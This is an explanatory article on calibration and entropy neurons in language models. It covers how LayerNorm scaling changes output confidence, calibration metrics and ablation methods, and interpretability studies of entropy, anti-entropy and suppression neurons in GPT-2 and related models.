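# Identifying the functional role of calibration neurons in language model circuits

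## How a language model turns its internal state into probabilities

Calibration neurons are individual units inside a language model that appear to adjust how confident its next-token prediction is, more than which token it predicts. A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model is well calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability should be correct.

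Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, began to describe calibration neurons in 2023 and 2024, working with small open models such as GPT-2. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the most detailed early account. The term "calibration neuron" covers neurons that work in different ways. To find the role of any one of them, researchers have to trace the circuit it belongs to, which consists of the components that activate it and the path by which its effect reaches the output. That path runs through a few steps of arithmetic at the end of the network.

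### From the residual stream to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

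The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons. Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the normalized residual stream x and passes it through a nonlinear function σ. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation:

nᵢ = σ(aᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ holds the neuron's input weights and bᵢ is a constant. The neuron contributes nᵢwᵢ, its activation times a fixed vector of output weights wᵢ. The MLP adds these contributions, plus a constant vector, to the residual stream. A neuron's contribution therefore always lies along the same line, and only its size and occasionally its sign depend on the text.

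After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream with an operation called LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s + β, where s = √(Var(x) + ε)

In this formula, m is the mean of the vector's entries and s is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε included to prevent division by zero. Training sets the vectors γ and β, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The LayerNorm scale, s, is central to much of the research on calibration neurons. LLaMA2, a later model family from Meta, uses a variant called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean or add β but still divides by the size of the vector.

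The unembedding matrix U then turns the normalized vector into one score per token, the logit:

z = U · LN(x)

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so this step maps 768 numbers to 50,257. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and sum to 1:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

A neuron in the last layer can change the output in two ways. It can write in a direction that the unembedding matrix U converts into higher logits for some tokens and lower logits for others. It can also make the whole vector larger, which raises s and shrinks every other contribution to the logits. According to Stolfo and colleagues, entropy neurons act in the second way, by writing into U's effective null space, the directions that U maps to nearly zero.

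### What softmax ignores and what it does not

Adding the same constant c to all logits doesn't change the probabilities. Each exponential becomes exp(c) · exp(zₜ), and the factor exp(c) cancels between numerator and denominator. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities. A neuron that raises all logits equally therefore doesn't change the probabilities by doing so.

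Dividing all the logits by the same number does change the probabilities. Halving every logit in the toy example, to 1, 0.5 and 0, gives probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The tokens stay in the same order, but the most likely one becomes less likely. The divisor is called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Increasing the LayerNorm scale s has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature, because s divides everything in the logits except the constant part that comes from β.

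Engineers use this property to correct overconfident models after training. In temperature scaling, they choose one divisor using a validation set and apply it to every prediction. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried this on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Calibration error fell from 0.195 to 0.113, and accuracy stayed the same because temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers. But a single temperature treats every input alike, so a neuron whose activation varies with the text could in principle do better.

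### Entropy, loss and calibration error

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that maximum is about 10.8 with natural logarithms. In the toy example, halving the logits raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02. Entropy depends only on the model's output, so a researcher can compute it without knowing the right answer.

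Calculating the cross-entropy loss requires knowing the correct next token. For a single prediction, the loss is −log p(correct token), so it is high when the model is confident in a wrong token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, lowers the average of this loss.

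Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, and the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compute it in the common way, with predictions sorted by confidence into ten bins of equal width:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 70 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

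The same 200 predictions show that entropy and calibration are different. If each question has two possible answers, lower confidence in the favoured answer means higher entropy. A neuron that lowered confidence by 0.05 on every question would therefore raise entropy on all 200. The first group's confidence would fall to 0.75 and the second's to 0.55, leaving both groups off by 0.05 and the ECE still at 0.05. A neuron that lowered confidence by 0.1 in the first group only would bring the ECE to zero, while one that lowered it by 0.05 in the second group only would raise the ECE to 0.075. Raising entropy improves calibration where the model is overconfident and worsens it elsewhere, so an experiment that records only entropy cannot determine whether a neuron improves calibration.

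A low ECE can also be misleading. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random among four options, with 25% confidence in each, has an ECE of zero. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) explain that ECE is also low when a model's confidence is nearly the same on every question and happens to lie close to its average accuracy, even though that confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. They therefore show the full distribution of confidence scores next to the ECE.

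### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Pretraining has no explicit calibration objective, but the cross-entropy loss rewards calibration because correcting miscalibrated probabilities lowers the average loss. In the earlier example of 100 two-option predictions made at 0.8, 70 were correct, and the average loss was 0.639. If the model had assigned 0.7 to the same answers, the average loss would have been 0.611.

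Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, built a theory on this observation. They work at Apple, and their interest is in whole answers, not single tokens. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning, so they group a model's possible outputs by meaning and take the probability of the largest group as its "semantic confidence". The argument has three steps:

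1. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss cannot be reduced by a certain family of adjustments. Each adjustment has the form "whenever the confidence in the top answer is 80%, make all strings with that answer less (or more) likely by a set amount". This equivalence has a full proof.
2. Pretraining removes any error that the model could easily learn to correct. This is an assumption, with proofs only of weaker versions.
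3. The adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token. A model produces text token by token, so it has to start shifting probability at the beginning of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small added circuit can carry out the adjustment if it has access to these running confidences. That such a circuit is easy to represent does not strictly imply that training finds it.

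The theory predicts that base models (those with pretraining only) are calibrated on questions they answer directly. It does not predict calibration for models that were later trained to optimize something other than cross-entropy, or for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, because the final answer is then hard to foresee from the question.

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and drew 50 answers per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. The researchers also tested the mechanism by training a small set of extra weights on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question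 alone. Calibration error was low where this was easy and mostly high where it was hard. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation over 15 points.

The theory gives a reason why a pretrained network would develop some correction for overconfidence, but it doesn't require dedicated neurons. The correction could sit in a few units or be spread over all the weights.

### What later training and reasoning do to it

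After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how this affects calibration by comparing six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones, though the tuned ones answered more questions correctly. Putting the questions in chat format raised the tuned models' average ECE to 0.22. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that, in general, base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and later training makes their calibration worse.

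Calibration depends on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models in the Mistral-7B lineage. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were markedly better calibrated than a version with a further round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and in the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly attribute the worse calibration to "instruction-tuning procedures", where the first version had "RL instruction-tuning".

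Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for misplaced confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the optimum puts all probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, but the reward does nothing to prevent such a collapse. In their experiment with Qwen3-8B, average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of the calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

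This damage can be avoided. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which rewards that depend on the model's confidence encourage both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B on mathematics from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

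The evidence on chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is less settled. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was well below 100%. Müller and colleagues, however, found that agreement between sampled answers remained a well-calibrated signal through long scientific reasoning, in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. One of Müller and colleagues' main statistics is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if a model is underconfident in every bin.

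Müller and colleagues found that the single-token probabilities of the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral concentrated on one option. Those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, also reasoning models, stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as those of the base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training set-ups.

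Much of the early work on calibration neurons used GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA2 7B, which are base models. Separate experiments are needed to find out what the same neurons do after heavy post-training.

### Ways of intervening on a neuron

To find out what a neuron does, researchers run the model, replace the neuron's activation with another value and compare the outputs. This is called ablation when the purpose is to remove the neuron's contribution. The replacement value determines what the experiment measures. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.5, but is 3.0 on one token and 0.1 on another.

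| Intervention | 3.0 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | What happens if the neuron adds nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does its variation from input to input contribute? |
| Clipped ablation | 0.5 | 0.1 | What does its above-average activation contribute? |
| Activation fixing, here at 6 | 6 | 6 | What can the neuron do to the output at a chosen level? |

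Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, which is not inherently a neutral value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. If a neuron is always active to some degree, later computation has adapted to that constant input, and zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the neuron's contribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which uses zero ablation on attention heads, therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the head is necessary under complete removal.

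Mean ablation keeps the constant part. For neuron i in the last layer it changes the final residual stream from x to

x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ

where n̄ᵢ is the average activation over a reference set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the effect as deleting the information that varies across the reference set and preserving what is constant across it. The result thus depends on the set. An average over ordinary web text and an average over repeated text can be very different numbers for the same neuron.

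Stolfo and colleagues used clipped ablation to test the effect of keeping a neuron's activation from rising above its usual level. This method does not raise the activation on tokens where it is low, so it suits a neuron that is thought to act by switching on.

Replacing a component's output with any other value can do damage unrelated to the lost information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish "deletion", the loss of what the component carried about the input, from "spoofing", in which the new value gives later layers misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model least. On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name, using this constant caused only 11% of the damage of zero ablation and 33% of the damage of mean ablation for the median component. The size of an ablation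 effect therefore depends partly on the method, though the proportions may be different for single neurons because the components tested were attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

### Three claims about a neuron

Researchers make claims of different strengths about calibration neurons, often in similar words. The weakest is that a neuron's activation correlates with the model's confidence. A stronger one is that changing the activation changes the confidence. The strongest is that the model uses the neuron to regulate confidence, meaning that in ordinary operation the neuron responds to some feature of the input by making the output more or less certain where appropriate.

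Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why evidence for a weaker claim does not necessarily support a stronger one. Even if a property of the output can be decoded from a layer's activations, an earlier layer may cause both, and the activations may play no part in producing the output. An intervention rules this out, but it supports only a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested, not the claim that the component is *the* mechanism for the behaviour.

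This point matters especially for confidence, because the LayerNorm scale s depends on the whole residual stream. Almost any neuron in the last layer, if fixed at a high enough value, will enlarge the residual stream vector, raise s and change the entropy. Showing that a neuron can change confidence is therefore weak evidence of its role without comparing it with other neurons and considering the activations it reaches on real text.

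Showing that the model uses the neuron to adjust its confidence requires still more evidence. The neuron must activate on ordinary text when the model's confidence should change. Ablating it in those cases must make the model's probabilities fit the facts less well, which can be tested only by comparing them with the correct answers. The effect should also disappear when the experimenter blocks the pathway through which the neuron is thought to act.

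## A GPT-2 neuron that changes entropy without favouring any token

The first evidence of entropy neurons came from a visualization tool in *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023). The tool draws GPT-2's computation as a graph and labels each part with the token it favours most. It finds these labels with the logit lens, which treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final residual stream and turns it into a probability for every token. In the graphs for GPT-2 Medium, some neurons seemed to be active all the time.

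Katz and Belinkov checked this on 100 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. In each of layers 18 to 23, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but projecting the weights with the logit lens gave an unusually even distribution over the vocabulary, so the neurons seemed to have little influence on which token the model predicted. Katz and Belinkov guessed that they act as a kind of regularization, or as a bias that adds a constant to the residual stream, and named them "regularization neurons".

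They acknowledge that they had no interventions to test the guess. A consistently high rank also does not imply a constant contribution, because a neuron can stay among the 100 most active while its activation varies between, say, 3 and 6. A constant contribution could at most act like a fixed temperature. The prompts made such variation harder to see, because the model had answered all of them correctly and lowering its confidence would have helped little.

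### A large weight vector that barely moves the logits

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, independently found the same type of neuron. They mainly wanted to know whether models trained from different random weights end up with the same neurons. They used five training runs each of Stanford's replications of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Their neuron numbers refer to one of these Stanford models, so neuron 945 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium is a different neuron.

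Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with a large weight norm, meaning a long weight vector, because the training procedure included weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In its simplest form, the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the decay and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. If w has no effect on the loss, the gradient is zero and the weight only shrinks. With ηλ = 0.00001, for example, an unused weight would lose about 98% of its size in 400,000 steps. A weight can stay large only if the gradient keeps pushing it outward, which happens when a larger weight reduces the loss. A large norm therefore suggests that a neuron is useful, though it gives no hint of what the neuron does.

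Most of the neurons with the largest norms responded mainly to the marker at the beginning of a text. Neuron 945 in layer 23 (23.945) was an exception. It had the 15th largest norm and the lowest logit variance of any neuron in the model.

Logit variance measures how unevenly a neuron's output weights affect the logits of different tokens. Stolfo and colleagues, who adopted the measure, define it in a normalized form:

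LogitVar(w) = Varₜ [ (uₜ · w) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖w‖) ]

Here uₜ is the row of the unembedding matrix U that produces the logit of token t. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between that row and the neuron's output weights w, and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are three tokens. If the cosines are 0.6, 0 and 0, the neuron favours the first token and the logit variance is 0.08. If all three are 0.2, the neuron raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, and the logit variance is zero. Dividing by the norms makes the measure depend only on the direction of w, so a neuron can have a large norm and a low logit variance.

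Neuron 23.945 is in the last layer, so it can affect the prediction only through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix. It barely changes the logits relative to each other, but its weights stayed large despite weight decay, so it probably affects the output in some other way.

This neuron's large weight norm helped to identify it, but entropy neurons don't always have large norms. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, a later and larger model, have smaller weight norms than other neurons.

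### How a larger residual stream lowers confidence

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron acts through the LayerNorm scale. To see how, let x be the final residual stream without the neuron's contribution. The neuron adds nw, its activation times its output weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, so it is enough to consider vectors whose entries average zero. The LayerNorm scale is then s = ‖x‖ / √d, where d is the number of entries and the tiny constant ε is left out. Multiplying γ into U and leaving out the constant part from β, the new logits are

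z′ = U(x + nw) / s′ = (Ux + nUw) / s′

where s′ is the LayerNorm scale after the neuron has added its vector. If Uw is zero, or has the same value for every token, the second term makes no difference after softmax. This leaves

z′ = Ux / s′ = (s / s′) z

The neuron has in effect set the temperature to s′ / s.

For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose the residual stream x has a variance of 1, and the neuron adds a vector that is orthogonal to x and that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. If this vector raises the variance to 4, the LayerNorm scale rises from 1 to 2 and the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

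The neuron does not always raise entropy, however. The squared norm of the new residual stream is

‖x + nw‖² = ‖x‖² + 2n(x · w) + n²‖w‖²

The last term is never negative. The middle term depends on the angle between x and w. If they are orthogonal, it is zero, and any activation makes the residual stream longer. If x already points partly against w, then x · w is negative, and a positive activation cancels some of what is there. The residual stream becomes shorter as long as

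0 < n < −2(x · w) / ‖w‖²

and is shortest halfway through this range. In that range the logits grow and entropy falls. At higher activations the squared term takes over and entropy rises above its original level.

The table continues the example with ‖w‖² / d = 3. In the opposed case, (x · w) / d is −1.5.

| Activation n | Variance, x orthogonal to w | Top probability | Variance, x opposed to w | Top probability |
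|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.53 | 7 | 0.59 |

At an activation of 0.5, the same neuron makes the model less confident in one context and more confident in the other, so its effect on confidence depends on what the earlier layers have written along its direction, as well as on its weights and activation.

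### Fixing the neuron's activation

To test their explanation, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of neuron 23.945 at increasingly large values and measured the effect on the output. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding any in the top tenth for weight norm or the bottom tenth for logit variance.

Fixing neuron 23.945's activation at higher values greatly increased the LayerNorm scale and also raised entropy, while the rank of the correct next token stayed mostly the same. The random neurons had no comparable effect. These results match the LayerNorm explanation's predictions.

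However, the control group excluded neurons with large norms, so any neuron in it would have had a smaller effect on the LayerNorm scale at the same activation. The experiment shows that 23.945 differs from ordinary neurons, but it does not separate the effect of its large norm from that of its low logit variance. A stronger control would have used neurons with equally large norms and ordinary logit variance, which should also raise the LayerNorm scale but change the ranking of the tokens much more.

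The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident. The three-token example shows why. Halving the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct, and lowers it from 2.14 to 1.41 if the second one is. If the third token is never correct, halving the logits lowers the average loss when the first token is correct less than about 74% of the time, and raises it otherwise. The model had given the first token a probability of 0.87, so the change helps only if that was too high by more than about 13 percentage points.

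Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that the effect of forcing a neuron to take a chosen value does not necessarily imply that the model uses the neuron as a general mechanism for uncertainty. They also saw cases in which raising the activation of 23.945 lowered entropy, and suggested that the true mechanism might be more complicated. One possible reason, based on the expansion of the squared norm, is that this would happen wherever the residual stream already pointed against the neuron's output weights. They did not report checking whether it did in those cases.

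Later experiments filled some of these gaps. Stolfo and colleagues separated these neurons' effect through LayerNorm from their direct effect on the logits, and studied how strongly they activate on ordinary text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy far more than loss.

### A second neuron that writes in the opposite direction

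Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the previous layer, 22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). It also has a large norm. When they repeated the experiment with this neuron, the LayerNorm scale and the average entropy fell, so they called it an "anti-entropy neuron".

A neuron can shorten the residual stream only by cancelling part of it. For 22.2882 to lower the LayerNorm scale, the residual stream must therefore tend to have a component roughly along the direction in which 23.945 writes. If both neurons add vectors of length L, the squared length of the sum is 2L²(1 − 0.886), or about 0.23L², compared with L² for either vector alone.

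Based on this pair, Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the model may have one or more "global uncertainty directions" in the residual stream, along which different neurons can raise or lower its overall confidence. They found an even more pronounced pair in GPT-2 Small. This suggestion fits the geometry, but fixing one neuron at a time cannot show whether the two work in coordination. Neuron 22.2882 can also affect the prediction in more ways than 23.945, because the attention heads and MLP of layer 23 receive its output. Some of its effect on entropy may come through them.

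### Suppression neurons in the last layers

Entropy neurons rescale all the logits at once. In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues describe a much larger group of neurons that may adjust confidence more selectively, by lowering the logits of a particular set of tokens. One of these suppression neurons in GPT-2 Medium suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another suppresses numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Prediction neurons instead raise the logits of a particular set of tokens.

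To find both types automatically, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the shape of the distribution of a neuron's effects across the vocabulary. They used two standard statistics of these effects, whose values are v, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

skew = E[(v − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(v − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. Among neurons with high kurtosis, a positive skew indicates a prediction neuron and a negative skew indicates a suppression neuron. More recently, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) supports using kurtosis this way. It compared neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and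 95% of them in OLMo-7B. In OLMo-2 7B, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, so the model learns this property.

In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the end of the network. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, which could have caused this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

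Unexpectedly, the suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for instance, tended to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues inferred that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Because the model has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens, they proposed an "ensemble hypothesis", in which many neurons with partly independent errors combine to give a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next.

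Lowering every logit in a set by the same amount can correct overconfidence about that set. If the model gives all years together a probability of 0.9, the odds of a year are 9 to 1. Lowering the logit of every year by 1 divides these odds by e (about 2.72), and the probability falls to 0.77. The relative probabilities of individual years do not change. An entropy neuron could not make this correction alone, because it would also make the individual years more equally likely.

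The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, because any neuron that detects contexts in which years are likely will be active before years, whether or not the model would be overconfident without it. Gurnee and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly by ablating the suppression neurons and comparing the probability that the model gives to years with how often years occur. They also did not check whether the errors of the different neurons are independent, which matters because averaging does little to reduce errors that the neurons share.

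*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the analysis to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers of every model. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the intermediate prediction, computed with the logit lens, rose in these last layers. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model tones down overconfident predictions. They also point out that suppression neurons could instead sharpen the distribution by lowering the logits of tokens other than the most likely one. Suppression neurons and entropy neurons are both found in the layers where entropy rises, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

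Lad and colleagues also tested the idea of an ensemble more directly. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether the next token would be "ing" from the activations of 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron probe, and probes on groups of prediction neurons were sometimes more accurate than the model. This shows that the neurons carry partly different information about the next token. It is weaker evidence that the model combines them as an ensemble, because the probes learned their own way of combining them. The experiment measured accuracy, not calibration.

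### Which shared neurons persist through training

Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that recur across models by comparing activations over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, averaged across those models, exceeded the same average for random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 Medium model passed this test, and about 4% of those in GPT-2 Small. They identified neuron 23.945 by its weights instead, although their conclusion lists changing entropy among the roles of some universal neurons.

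In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons through training by comparing activations on 5 million tokens in the five Stanford versions of GPT-2 Small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then to 5.71%. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This figure was consistently above 90% in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable.

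When Nandan and colleagues zeroed the universal neurons' output, the model's predictions changed substantially and the loss rose. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Zeroing "all non-universal neurons" reportedly changed very little, which would be remarkable because they make up about 95% of the MLP neurons. This result needs replication before it can support the conclusion that the universal neurons are the core of what the model has learned.

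Entropy neurons are in the last layers, which Nandan and colleagues found to be stable. If they are among the universal neurons there, they probably take on their role in the first quarter of training and keep it. But Nandan and colleagues did not examine entropy neurons separately. They also measured only the loss and the overall change in the output distribution, which don't distinguish a change in the predicted token from a change in the model's confidence.

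## Measuring how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that neuron 23.945 lowers confidence by raising the LayerNorm scale, but they did not block that route to see whether the effect disappeared. Stolfo and colleagues ran this kind of test on neurons in the last layer. They ablated the neurons once in the ordinary way and once with the LayerNorm scale held at its original value, then compared the effects on the loss. Their experiments, on small open models with up to 7 billion parameters, are still the main evidence that entropy neurons work through LayerNorm.

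### Two routes from a neuron to the output

A last-layer neuron can affect the output by two routes:

- **The direct route.** The unembedding matrix U converts the neuron's output vector into higher logits for some tokens and lower logits for others.
- **The LayerNorm route.** The vector also changes the LayerNorm scale s, which rescales everything else in the residual stream.

Stolfo and colleagues studied only last-layer neurons because neurons in earlier layers can also act through later attention heads and MLPs.

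Interpretability researchers often estimate a neuron's role by multiplying its output weights by U to see which tokens the neuron favours. This shortcut, called direct logit attribution, measures only the direct route. Stolfo and colleagues point out that it would miss a neuron that works by changing s.

### Total effect and direct effect

As before, mean ablation of neuron i changes the final residual stream from x to

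x⁻ⁱ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ

The total effect is the average size of the resulting change in the loss ℒ, with both routes open:

TE(i) = E | ℒ(U · LN(x)) − ℒ(U · LN(x⁻ⁱ)) |

Here E stands for the average over many tokens of text, and the vertical bars turn every change into a positive number. For the direct effect, Stolfo and colleagues used the same ablated vector but divided it by the scale from the original run:

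DE(i) = E | ℒ(U · LN(x)) − ℒ(U · LN*(x⁻ⁱ)) |

LN*(x⁻ⁱ) = γ ⊙ (x⁻ⁱ − m(x⁻ⁱ)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Only the denominator is frozen. The mean m is still that of the ablated vector, and so is everything else above the fraction line.

The share of the effect that LayerNorm mediates is then

1 − DE(i) / TE(i)

Suppose ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, and by 0.002 when the scale is frozen. The mediated share is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. In the earlier three-token example, U maps the neuron's vector to zero, so freezing the scale would remove the whole effect and the share would be 1. A neuron that acts only by raising the logits of a few tokens and leaves s almost unchanged would have a share close to 0.

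Stolfo and colleagues use a ratio instead of measuring the LayerNorm route by itself, by changing s and leaving the rest alone, because a neuron that strongly promotes one token can also have a long output vector. Such a neuron would change s considerably and have a large effect through LayerNorm, although its main function is to promote the token. Its direct effect would be large too, which keeps the ratio low.

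### Why the share is not a true percentage

On any single token, the total change in the loss is exactly the direct change plus the further change from letting s move. Averages of these signed changes would add up in the same way, but a neuron that raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others could have an average effect near zero and look unimportant. The experimenters avoided this by averaging absolute values, so the averages for the two parts need not add up to the average for the total.

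The table gives three invented cases, each with two tokens.

| Case | Total changes in loss | Direct changes in loss | TE | DE | 1 − DE/TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm route dominates | +0.012, −0.008 | +0.002, −0.002 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Routes add on one token and cancel on the other | +0.020, 0 | +0.010, +0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Routes oppose each other on both tokens | +0.005, +0.005 | +0.010, +0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | −1 |

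In the middle row, the LayerNorm route changes the loss by 0.010 on each token, as much as the direct route does, yet the mediated share is zero. In the bottom row the share is negative, which a proportion of a whole cannot be. A share of 0.8 therefore means that freezing the scale removes 80% of the average size of the effect, not that 80% of the neuron's influence flows through LayerNorm.

The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the effect or whether the neuron makes predictions better or worse. A neuron with a total effect of 0.00001 could have a mediated share of 0.9 and still not matter in practice.

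### The result in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues first applied the test to GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens from C4, a dataset of web text. They picked six candidate entropy neurons with large weight norms and low logit variance from the last layer and compared them with 100 randomly selected neurons.

For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and for some the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. Most of these neurons' effect on the loss therefore depends on the change in s.

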